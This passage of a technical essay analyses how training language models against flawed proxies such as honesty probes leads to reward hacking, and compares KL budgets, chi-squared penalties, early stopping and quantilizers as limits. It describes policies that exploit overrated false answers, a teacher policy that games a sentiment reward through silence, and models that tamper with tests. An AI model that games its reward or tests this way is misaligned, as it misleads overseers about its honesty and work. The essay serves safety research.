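Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, which can reweight whole answers in any such way by changing their token probabilities. The extension requires the score to depend only on the finished text, as it does with a frozen reader. If a KL penalty replaces the KL cap, the objective has no maximum when the score is heavy-tailed, because the sum that normalizes the tilted distribution is infinite for every β.

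The theorem proves that these policies exist but doesn't show that RL will find them. A run the size of the factuality experiment by Prasad and colleagues samples about 12 million answers. If they all came from the original model, about 12 would be above the threshold in the first row, and almost certainly none would be above the threshold in the second. RL could therefore easily find only the exploit that has a KL divergence of 1.06 nats.

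When the error is light-tailed and independent of the value, optimization raises the value. The tilt splits into two factors, exp(λ(V + X)) = exp(λV)·exp(λX), so training changes the distribution of values exactly as it would if V itself were the reward. As β falls, the average value keeps rising, without limit if V has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues state this for all light-tailed errors, but it needs a slightly stronger condition. If X exceeds x with probability e^(−x), the tilted distribution no longer exists once λ reaches 1, so the average value can't rise past the level it approaches there. Normally distributed errors don't have this problem.

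Independence is harder to defend. *Catastrophic Goodhart* includes an example where V is standard normal and the score is exactly right whenever V is outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, it has a normal error with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V. An honesty probe would behave like this if it were accurate on clear cases and noisy on ambiguous ones. As the threshold on the score rises, nearly all the answers above it are ambiguous ones with large errors, and their average honesty approaches 1 instead of growing indefinitely. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the most honest of the ambiguous answers need the smallest errors to pass, which makes it 1.)

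Kwa and colleagues also examined the score distributions of two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked light-tailed on text written by a chat model, but it was unclear whether they were light-tailed on random tokens. The researchers then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and value explains the overoptimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, because the reward models seemed light-tailed.

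### What a bounded probe score changes

A probe score σ(h·w) lies between 0 and 1, so it has no heavy tail and the theorem doesn't apply. With a KL budget of K nats, the average score can rise by at most √(K/2), which is 0.035 when K is 0.0024.

The raw logit h·w is a riskier reward than the squashed score. When an answer's probability of honesty rises from 0.999 to 0.999999, its squashed score rises by less than 0.001, but its logit rises by 6.9, as much as it would from 0.5 to 0.999. Strictly speaking, a logit can't be heavy-tailed either, because a model with a limited context has a finite number of possible outputs, but Kwa and colleagues treat a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The squashing also has to apply to each answer, because if a developer squashes only the average logit, a few enormous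 logits can still push the score to its ceiling with almost no KL divergence.

A bounded score rules out huge gains from tiny KL budgets, but it doesn't make an ordinary budget safe. The sigmoid preserves the ranking of the answers, so best-of-n picks the same answer from the squashed scores as from the logits. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the average over all answers as the threshold rises. Squashing doesn't affect this result, because the same answers pass when the threshold is squashed too. In the example of the overrated one-in-a-thousand answer, no score exceeds 1, yet 5.6 nats of KL is enough to make most answers false.

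*Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the tail of a bounded score by how many of the original model's answers come close to the maximum. For an honesty probe, the content of those answers also matters. A developer could have people check the highest-scoring 0.1% of the original model's answers before training, which would reveal the overrated answers in this example.

### Close to an imitator, far from the people

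A KL limit is only as safe as its reference model. That model has usually been trained to imitate human text before RL begins, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose the people never forge documents, but the imitator gives forgery a probability of 1 in 1,000 because its training data can't rule it out. A policy that behaves exactly like the imitator, forgeries included, has a KL divergence of 0 nats from the imitator, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

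Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about people's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. We can amend any hypothesis to predict that, after a certain unprecedented event, people will do whatever earns the most reward. The amended hypothesis predicts all past behaviour equally well, so it loses weight only for its extra length. If the amendment takes 30 bits to write, the amended hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight. An RL policy can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward almost optimally, using about 30 bits (21 nats) of KL budget, however well the people behaved.

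More training data barely helps. The simplest event that has never happened can become more complex with more data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of the argument using Mixtral as both the reference model and the student in a conversation. The RL policy played the teacher and received reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. A fixed penalty was hard to tune because it no longer restrained the policy once the policy found a strategy with high enough reward, while a larger penalty prevented any learning. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget per conversation.

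With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The policy used most of its KL budget on the first few silences. After those, the reference model assigned high probability to more silence, so staying silent added very little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher was often silent too. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the reference model's conversations to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

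A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a troubled student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. Empty replies were at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend setting budgets for the whole output rather than per token.

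The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can move from imitation to simple behaviour with a small KL divergence, but it doesn't show that a language model will wait for an unprecedented event and then seek reward. The first finding may matter more for honesty. If the original model adopts a confident, deceptive persona in 1% of its answers, a policy can adopt it every time with a KL divergence of only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the original model, regardless of the length of the answers.

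Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and the remaining probability goes to requesting help from a person. If one of those hypotheses is correct, any policy within K nats of this reference is also within K nats of the human behavior that the reference imitates. Nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a language model.

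### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence averages ln r, so an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely adds only 6.9. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E_π[r] − 1.

Here the same answer adds 1,000. In the heavy-tailed construction, raising the threshold from 100 to 100,000 cuts the KL divergence from 1.06 to 0.0024 nats but increases the chi-squared divergence from about 10,000 to 10 million.

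Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee from this measure. Let ρ be the correlation between score and value over the original model's outputs. If ΔS and ΔV are the changes in their averages, and σ_S and σ_V their original standard deviations, then

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ)·(ΔS/σ_S − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

The errors don't have to be independent of the value or follow any particular distribution. Developers can estimate ρ by checking a sample of the original model's answers for honesty. If the right-hand side is positive after training, honesty has improved.

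In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, ρ is 0.996 if honest answers have a value of 1 and all others 0. A policy that gives only honest answers has χ² = 1, and the formula guarantees 91% of its actual improvement. A policy that gives only overrated false answers has χ² = 999 and loses all honesty, which the formula allows. The KL divergences of the two policies differ much less than their χ² values, at 0.69 and 6.9 nats.

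The bound can also be very conservative. In the value-plus-error example, the value rises however far the tilt goes, but the guarantee holds only up to 0.63 nats.

A related inequality applies to the error itself. If a probe's root-mean-square error on the original model's answers is ε, its average absolute error on the trained model's answers is at most ε·√(1 + χ²). Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a version of this to argue that KL penalties are too weak when training relies on a fixed set of human comparisons. Their own penalty adds half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence, and its optimum satisfies

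s(a) − s(b) = β·[(r(a) + ln r(a)) − (r(b) + ln r(b))].

When r is large, it is much larger than ln r. If scores range from 0 to 1, the combined penalty therefore limits the density ratio to about 1 + 1/β, up to a constant factor, compared with e^(1/β) under a KL penalty. With β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. In the three-answer example, the KL penalty keeps at least 90% of answers honest for β between 0.05 and about 0.22. The combined penalty does so for β between 0.002 and about 0.13, so β can be off by a much larger factor.

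The advantage of chi-squared over KL penalties is smaller in experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chat model on the scores of a small reward model and evaluated it with a larger one. The original model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best setting of each penalty, the median over five seeds was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. That gap is smaller than the variation between KL runs, though chi-squared gave more consistent results and worked over a wider range of settings.

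More recent work extends the idea. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* uses Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²), and proves that limiting them controls the average reward where a KL limit fails. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses an even broader family, arguing that KL doesn't make training robust enough.

Long answers are a serious obstacle for all these guarantees. Over independent tokens, 1 + χ² multiplies while KL divergence adds. In the earlier example, where steering raised a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.23, the chi-squared divergence is 0.19 per token. Over 300 tokens this compounds to about 10²³, which makes the bound on honesty useless. The average of r is also hard to estimate from samples, because a few rare answers dominate it.

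### Stopping when progress slows

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) developed a stopping rule based on the geometry of RL in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible lists form a convex shape with flat faces, whose corners come from policies that never act at random. Average reward is the dot product of this list with the list of rewards. The proxy and the true reward are therefore two directions in the same space, with an angle θ between them once we ignore components that no policy can affect.

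Training starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When training reaches a face, it can't continue straight ahead, so it turns and follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. After such a turn, the true reward may start to fall.

Suppose the current direction of movement makes an angle φ with the proxy. The true reward could be up to φ + θ away from that direction, so it might fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ. Here cos φ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of its maximum rate. The rule stops training when that fraction drops below sin θ. The printed pseudocode has this inequality reversed. With θ = 10°, training can continue until progress slows to 17% of the maximum rate, but with θ = 60° it must stop at 87%.

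If θ really is an upper bound on the angle, the true reward can't fall before the stopping point. If the rate of progress along the training path only declines, the stopping point also has the best worst-case result of any point on the path. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small grid worlds, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of 30,400 runs without the rule, and in none with it.

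Early stopping reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most of the others would still rise. If the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

### Where the angle could come from

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind the proxy, or from direct but expensive evaluations such as expert judgement. Labelling some of the original model's answers, the obvious approach for an honesty probe, measures something other than θ. In the three-answer example, the correlation of 0.996 over the original answers would correspond to an angle of about 5°, whereas the geometric angle is 76° because it counts all three kinds of answer equally, however rare they are.

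With the correct angle, steepest ascent from the original model stops at its first turn, when 62% of answers are honest and 38% are overrated. That is better than the original 50% and the 0% at the end of the path, but a mild KL penalty reaches 98%. With an assumed angle of 5°, the rule wouldn't stop before every answer was false. A reliable bound therefore has to cover answers that the original model almost never gives. A language model also has far too many possible answers for anyone to calculate the angle directly.

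Developers can instead stop training when a held-out behavioural measure gets worse. They save the model at regular intervals and check whether each version still answers honestly when it has an incentive to lie. If honesty falls, they return to an earlier version. This method requires no assumption about angles or tails, and it tests the answers that training produces. In the Countdown run that started from the stronger model, testing every 20 steps would have revealed the decline by step 40.

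A behavioural test can still miss a decline. If a model is honest on 80% of 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a 2-point fall between two versions could be noise. The test will also probably miss a lie that the model tells on only one prompt in a thousand.

A KL cap can complement this test by limiting how far the model moves between checks. Choosing the best cap requires a trial run with the same probe and training method, because the gold score in the 2022 experiments peaked at different divergences for different proxies.

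### Budgets for steering and edits

Setting a KL budget for a steering vector means choosing its strength, α. The experimenter generates whole answers to realistic prompts at one small strength and measures the total KL divergence. At small strengths, the divergence is roughly proportional to α², so if α = 2 gives 20 nats, α = 1 should give about 5 and α = 0.45 about 1. A second measurement at the chosen strength checks this estimate, and a limit on cross-entropy can guard against broken text. The vector then stays fixed, so the model does not drift further from the original over time and early stopping is not needed.

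Unlike a KL limit on RL, one on steering mainly controls side effects. The results of Kwa, Cohen and their colleagues are worrying because RL searches among all the policies within a budget and may find the worst of them. A fixed vector gives just one of those policies, and nobody chose it for its high score. A KL limit on steering also doesn't prevent causal Goodhart, since a vector that raises the probe's reading without changing any text has a divergence of 0 nats.

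Weight edits need one KL budget for the prompts they should affect and another for all other prompts, because an average over all prompts would hide the difference. For example, an honesty edit may have to change answers substantially when the model has a reason to lie, but it should have a much smaller budget for ordinary requests.

After several edits, the experimenter should measure divergence from the original model, not from the previous version. Suppose the original model gives a false answer once in a thousand times, and each of ten edits doubles the odds of that answer. No edit moves the model more than 0.06 nats from the previous version, but after the tenth edit the model gives the false answer half the time and is 2.8 nats from the original.

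## Quantilization and how far the analogy holds

A KL budget limits an average over answers, so a rare answer can become thousands of times more likely without exceeding it. A quantilizer instead limits how many times more likely any answer can become than it was under a base distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in a 2016 workshop paper as a safer alternative to maximizing a score. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, suggests using the actions a person would be likely to take as the base distribution. The quantilizer would then behave like a compromise between that person and a maximizer.

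### The definition and the guarantee

A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q, and returns one of them at random in proportion to its original probability. If t is the score at the edge of the top fraction, then

Q(y) = π₀(y)/q for s(y) > t, and Q(y) = 0 for s(y) < t.

The output that scores exactly t gets whatever probability remains. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses essentially this definition and orders tied outputs arbitrarily. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the original model, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

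No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. This includes the output at the edge, because the outputs scoring t or higher make up at least a fraction q of the base distribution. For any cost c(y) that is never negative, it follows that

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y)·c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q)·c(y) = (1/q)·E_π₀[c].

Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of harmful answer once in 10,000 times. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer gives it at most once in 1,000 times, even if the probe ranks every harmful answer above every harmless one. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance what the harm looks like. A limit on KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. This quantilizer is 2.30 nats from the original model, but another policy at the same distance could give the harmful answer 32% of the time.

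The quantilizer also has the highest average score of any procedure with the same cap on density ratios, because it gives the top-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows. A looser cap would break the guarantee, since an output could then become more than 1/q times as likely, and it might be the only output with a cost.

The same inequality limits the effect of a probe's errors, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. Suppose people rate the honesty of a sample of the original model's answers from 0 to 1 and find that the probe overrates them by 0.02 on average. In the top tenth (q = 0.1), the average overrating is at most 0.2, so if those answers score 0.95 on average, their average honesty is at least 0.75. At q = 0.01 the limit is 2, which is uninformative because overrating can't exceed 1 on this scale.

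The 0.02 has to include only overrating, without subtracting underrating. A probe that overrates a tenth of answers by 0.5 and underrates another tenth by 0.5 has an average error of zero, yet the top tenth could consist entirely of overrated answers. Carey proves that a guarantee based on the net error gets weaker as the possible underrating grows, and disappears if neither kind of error has a limit. MIRI mentions a related weakness that arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

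### Density ratios of the other methods

Best-of-n has nearly the same guarantee. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the answer's original probability. The exact formula from Beirami and colleagues gives the same limit. If no two answers tie, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the probability that a random answer scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. This is at most n times F(y) − F⁻(y), which is the original probability of y.

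Best-of-10 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but it raises the average score less. If scores are normally distributed, the increase is 1.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for the quantilizer. Drawing 20 answers and returning one of the best two at random gives an increase between these. The cap is still exactly 10, because there are 20 draws and each has at most a one-in-two chance of being returned. Drawing more answers and picking at random from the top tenth comes closer to a true quantilizer.

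For the optimum of RL with a KL penalty, the density ratio is exp(s(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(s/β) over the original model's answers. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so the ratio is at most exp(1/β), the limit mentioned earlier. This limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and a number with 435 digits at β = 0.001.

Knowing the average original score, μ, can tighten this limit. Z is at least exp(μ/β), so the ratio is at most exp((1 − μ)/β). In the earlier example with one overrated answer in a thousand, μ is 0.55. At β = 0.1 the limit falls to about 90, and the overrated answer actually becomes 14 times as likely. But at β = 0.001 the tighter limit is still e⁴⁵⁰. These figures apply only to the theoretical optimum. RL updates don't cap density ratios, so a model that training has not brought to the optimum could exceed them.

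The chi-squared penalties described earlier avoid the exponential. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a sampling method based on one, with the density ratio

r(y) = max(0, (s(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the ratios average 1. *Best-of-Tails* classes it as a pessimistic strategy, meaning one designed to resist reward hacking. For scores between 0 and 1, the ratio can't exceed 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.1, this method makes 99.6% of answers honest in the three-answer example, compared with 98% for the KL optimum. It works like a quantilizer with a sloping edge, giving more weight to better answers instead of treating all survivors alike.

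For both steering and weight edits, the ratios multiply across tokens. In the earlier example, a vector raised a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.23 at each of 300 positions. A typical steered answer became about 4 billion times as likely, and an answer consisting only of that token about 10¹¹⁰ times. Even if no token became more than 1.05 times as likely, a 300-token answer could become 2 million times as likely. Keeping the whole answer within a factor of 10 would require a limit of 1.008 per token.

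The table shows how common a harm could become in the worst case, if the original model produces it once in 10,000 times.

| Procedure | Largest density ratio | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Linear reweighting, β = 0.1 | 11 | 0.11% |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 0.16% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| KL-penalized optimum, β = 0.1 | 22,000 | 69% |
| KL-penalized optimum, β = 0.001 | 10⁴³⁴ | nearly 100% |
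| Steering, 300 tokens | 10¹¹⁰ | no useful limit |

Filtering a fixed model's answers with a probe is thus very close to quantilization, and it is exactly quantilization if the cutoff passes the top fraction q. Steering resembles quantilization only in that neither searches for the highest score, and this similarity doesn't limit how much more common a harmful answer can become. But if the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no", any limit on how much steering can multiply that token's probability also applies to the whole answer.

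Quantilization can still help an experimenter choose a steering vector or a weight edit. Suppose the probe's score is far too high for one setting in a thousand, and the experimenter tests 1,000 random settings. Taking the highest-scoring setting gives up to a 63% chance of choosing one of these bad settings. Picking at random from the 100 highest-scoring settings reduces that chance to at most 1%. It also reduces the expected true improvement, from 2.29 to 1.24 in the earlier calculation, where the probe's error and the true improvement had equal variance. The candidates also have to be reasonable, so the list shouldn't include values of α that break the model.

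### One round or many

The guarantee for a single filter doesn't hold for repeated filtering. Suppose a developer keeps the top fraction q of a model's answers, trains the model to reproduce them, and does this k times. The selection compounds, as with repeated best-of-two sampling. In the ideal case, this is equivalent to filtering once at qᵏ, so the largest density ratio is 1/qᵏ, or 1,024 for ten rounds that each keep the better half.

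In the three-answer example, repeated halving has the following effect:

| Rounds | Honest | Ordinary dishonest | Overrated false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 96.8% | 0% | 3.2% | 0.81 |
| 8 | 74.4% | 0% | 25.6% | 0.85 |
| 9 | 48.8% | 0% | 51.2% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

The first round removes every ordinary dishonest answer and does almost no harm. Each later round roughly doubles the share of overrated answers. To stay within a total factor of 10 over ten rounds, a developer would have to keep 79% of the answers each round.

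This calculation assumes that retraining reproduces the survivors' distribution exactly, whereas a real model learns from a finite sample. If each round uses 1,000 answers, an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first round, in which case the filter can't select it. A neural network also generalizes, so it may start to write answers that were not among the survivors, and their density ratios can exceed the limit. The calculation also assumes that each answer's score stays the same. If the probe reads the retrained model instead of a frozen copy, representation drift can change the ranking between rounds. Once all the answers tie for the top score, further filtering can't favor any of them.

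Compounding also depends on keeping a fixed fraction of the answers in each round. If a developer instead keeps every answer that scores above 0.7, ideal retraining produces a model whose answers all pass, so the next round removes nothing. The largest density ratio then stays at 1 divided by the original pass rate, however many rounds follow. This is a good reason to prefer a fixed cutoff when filtering more than once. A fixed cutoff doesn't make RL with screening safe, though, because the task reward still selects among the answers that pass.

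The same multiplication can happen within a conversation. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses each of five replies separately, the conversation can become up to 100,000 times as likely as under the original model. This matters little if each reply carries a separate risk, because the expected total harm then rises by at most a factor of 10. But five true replies can together create a false impression, and the probability of such a combination can rise by up to the full factor of 100,000. Ranking whole conversations would restore the limit of 10 but would require sampling many complete conversations.

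### Tests and related methods

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, the agent scored points for moving right rather than for reaching the finish quickly. In Hopper, a simulated robot scored points for leaning forward rather than for travelling without falling over. In Video Pinball, the score left out a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human play, which closely resembles filtering a model's answers once and retraining on the ones that were kept.

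An agent trained by RL on the flawed score exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than that agent on the true measure. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation of all the human play, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

The theory explains little of this pattern. Only Video Pinball satisfied the conditions for a guarantee, but quantilization worked best in Hopper. The amount of data may be part of the reason, because the top 1% was about 38 recordings in Hopper and only 4 in Video Pinball. A network trained on so few examples poorly approximates the quantilizer in the proof.

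Quantilizers have had little testing on advanced systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses them among ways to limit optimization and notes that frontier developers have not tried most of these methods. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one participant calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Sampling from one is easy with a language model, by drawing a batch of answers and picking from the best. It is hard to get a single network to produce the same distribution without the extra samples.

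Some newer methods change the score or how a system uses it. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty for answers unlike the original model's typical ones, then applies best-of-n to the corrected score. A small n could be used as well, since best-of-n keeps density ratios at or below n for any score. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) maximizes one objective and requires the others only to reach an acceptable level. An honesty probe's score could be one of these other objectives, which would remove the incentive to push it above that level. The main objective could still be exploited, and the paper leaves the effect on overoptimization to future research.

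### Objections to quantilizers

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and the earlier argument by Cohen and colleagues, that an imitator may do things the people it imitates never would, also applies here. If the original model adopts a deceptive persona in 1% of its answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do so in 10%. The choice of base is especially important for agents that act in the world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses several decision rules, including quantilizers with a base that treats all options as equally likely. Such a base gives no special weight to ordinary behaviour, so a limit relative to it offers little protection.

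With a language model, developers can at least measure the base rate of a harm. If people check 30,000 of the original model's answers and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. This bound covers only the kinds of prompts they tested and the harms they could recognize. They would not count lies that fooled them, and the quantilizer could make those lies up to 1/q times as common.

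Demski and Garrabrant also object that lowering q seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization starts to do harm, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization.

The best reply is to choose q from measured errors, not from performance. If the probe overrates the original answers by 0.01 on average and the developer can accept an average of 0.1 among the selected answers, then q should be at least 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. If the error estimate is sound, this keeps the system on the safe side of the point where failure would begin, though it doesn't show where that point is. The limit is also conservative. In the three-answer example, average overrating is 0.151 (0.001 from the one-in-a-thousand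 answers and about 0.15 from ordinary dishonest ones), so for an acceptable error of 0.2 the rule requires a q of about 0.75 or more. It therefore forbids keeping the top half, even though 99.8% of those answers would be honest.

A third difficulty concerns systems that build or modify other systems. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a quantilizer has no special reason to use quantilization in its successors. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximizer if the base distribution rarely does. If the base does this once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it at most once in 100,000. That makes one dangerous choice of successor unlikely, but it doesn't ensure that later systems keep the same limit. With a probe filter, the developers run the filter rather than the model, so they would have to resist lowering q or adding rounds of retraining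 to get a better score.

Quantilization also depends on good behaviour being easier to find than exploits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* identifies this intuition as the basis for methods that limit optimization. The intuition holds in the three-answer example, where honest answers are 500 times as common as overrated ones. On a hard coding problem, however, the original model might write a correct program 1% of the time and tamper with the tests 5% of the time. If the score counts both as successes, the top 6% contains five hacks for every correct program, and no choice of q improves that ratio. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds that catastrophic outcomes persist in its toy models, but still suggests quantilizers as one possible way forward.

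### The "Goldilocks" result

Taylor's guarantee limits the harm from a flawed score, but it doesn't show that optimizing such a score mildly does any good. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result about this, which they call Goldilocks' law. In their model, an agent chooses a policy, which leads to an outcome, and a proxy reward scores the outcome. Their baseline, V₀, is the highest average true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward.

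They first show that a highly capable agent that maximizes the proxy needs an enormous amount of information about the true reward to avoid catastrophe, and that it needs more as individual outcomes become harder to attain. Suppose safety requires an average true reward of 0.5, an agent with an arbitrary goal averages 0.01, and even a capable agent could attain any particular outcome with an average probability of at most one in a million. The agent then needs at least 2.3 million bits. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share the same reward.

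Goldilocks' law concerns an agent that maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward minus its policy's KL divergence from a uniform mix of the best uninformed policies, so λ has the same role as 1/β. According to the theorem, for any positive number of bits, some proxy with at most that much information and some λ > 0 give an average true reward above V₀.

This is plausible because, for small λ, the average true reward changes by about λ times the covariance between proxy reward and true reward across the policies in the mix. If that covariance is positive on average, a small enough λ must increase the average true reward.

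The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. It requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and the best uninformed policies must sometimes differ in their true reward, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain by choosing among them. The penalty is infinite for any policy outside the mix, so the agent never uses one. The conclusion is also mild, because the theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and a suitable λ exist. It gives no method for finding them, no test of whether a particular proxy will work, and no estimate of how large the improvement will be. Marklund and colleagues write that limiting capabilities by the right amount yields valuable outcomes, but the improvement they prove could be tiny.

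A developer can check the corresponding condition for an honesty probe by labelling a sample of the original model's answers and calculating the covariance between score and honesty. In the three-answer example the covariance is 0.125, which correctly predicts that tilting with λ = 1 raises the share of honest answers from 50% to about 62%. It does not predict that the share falls to 14% at λ = 40.
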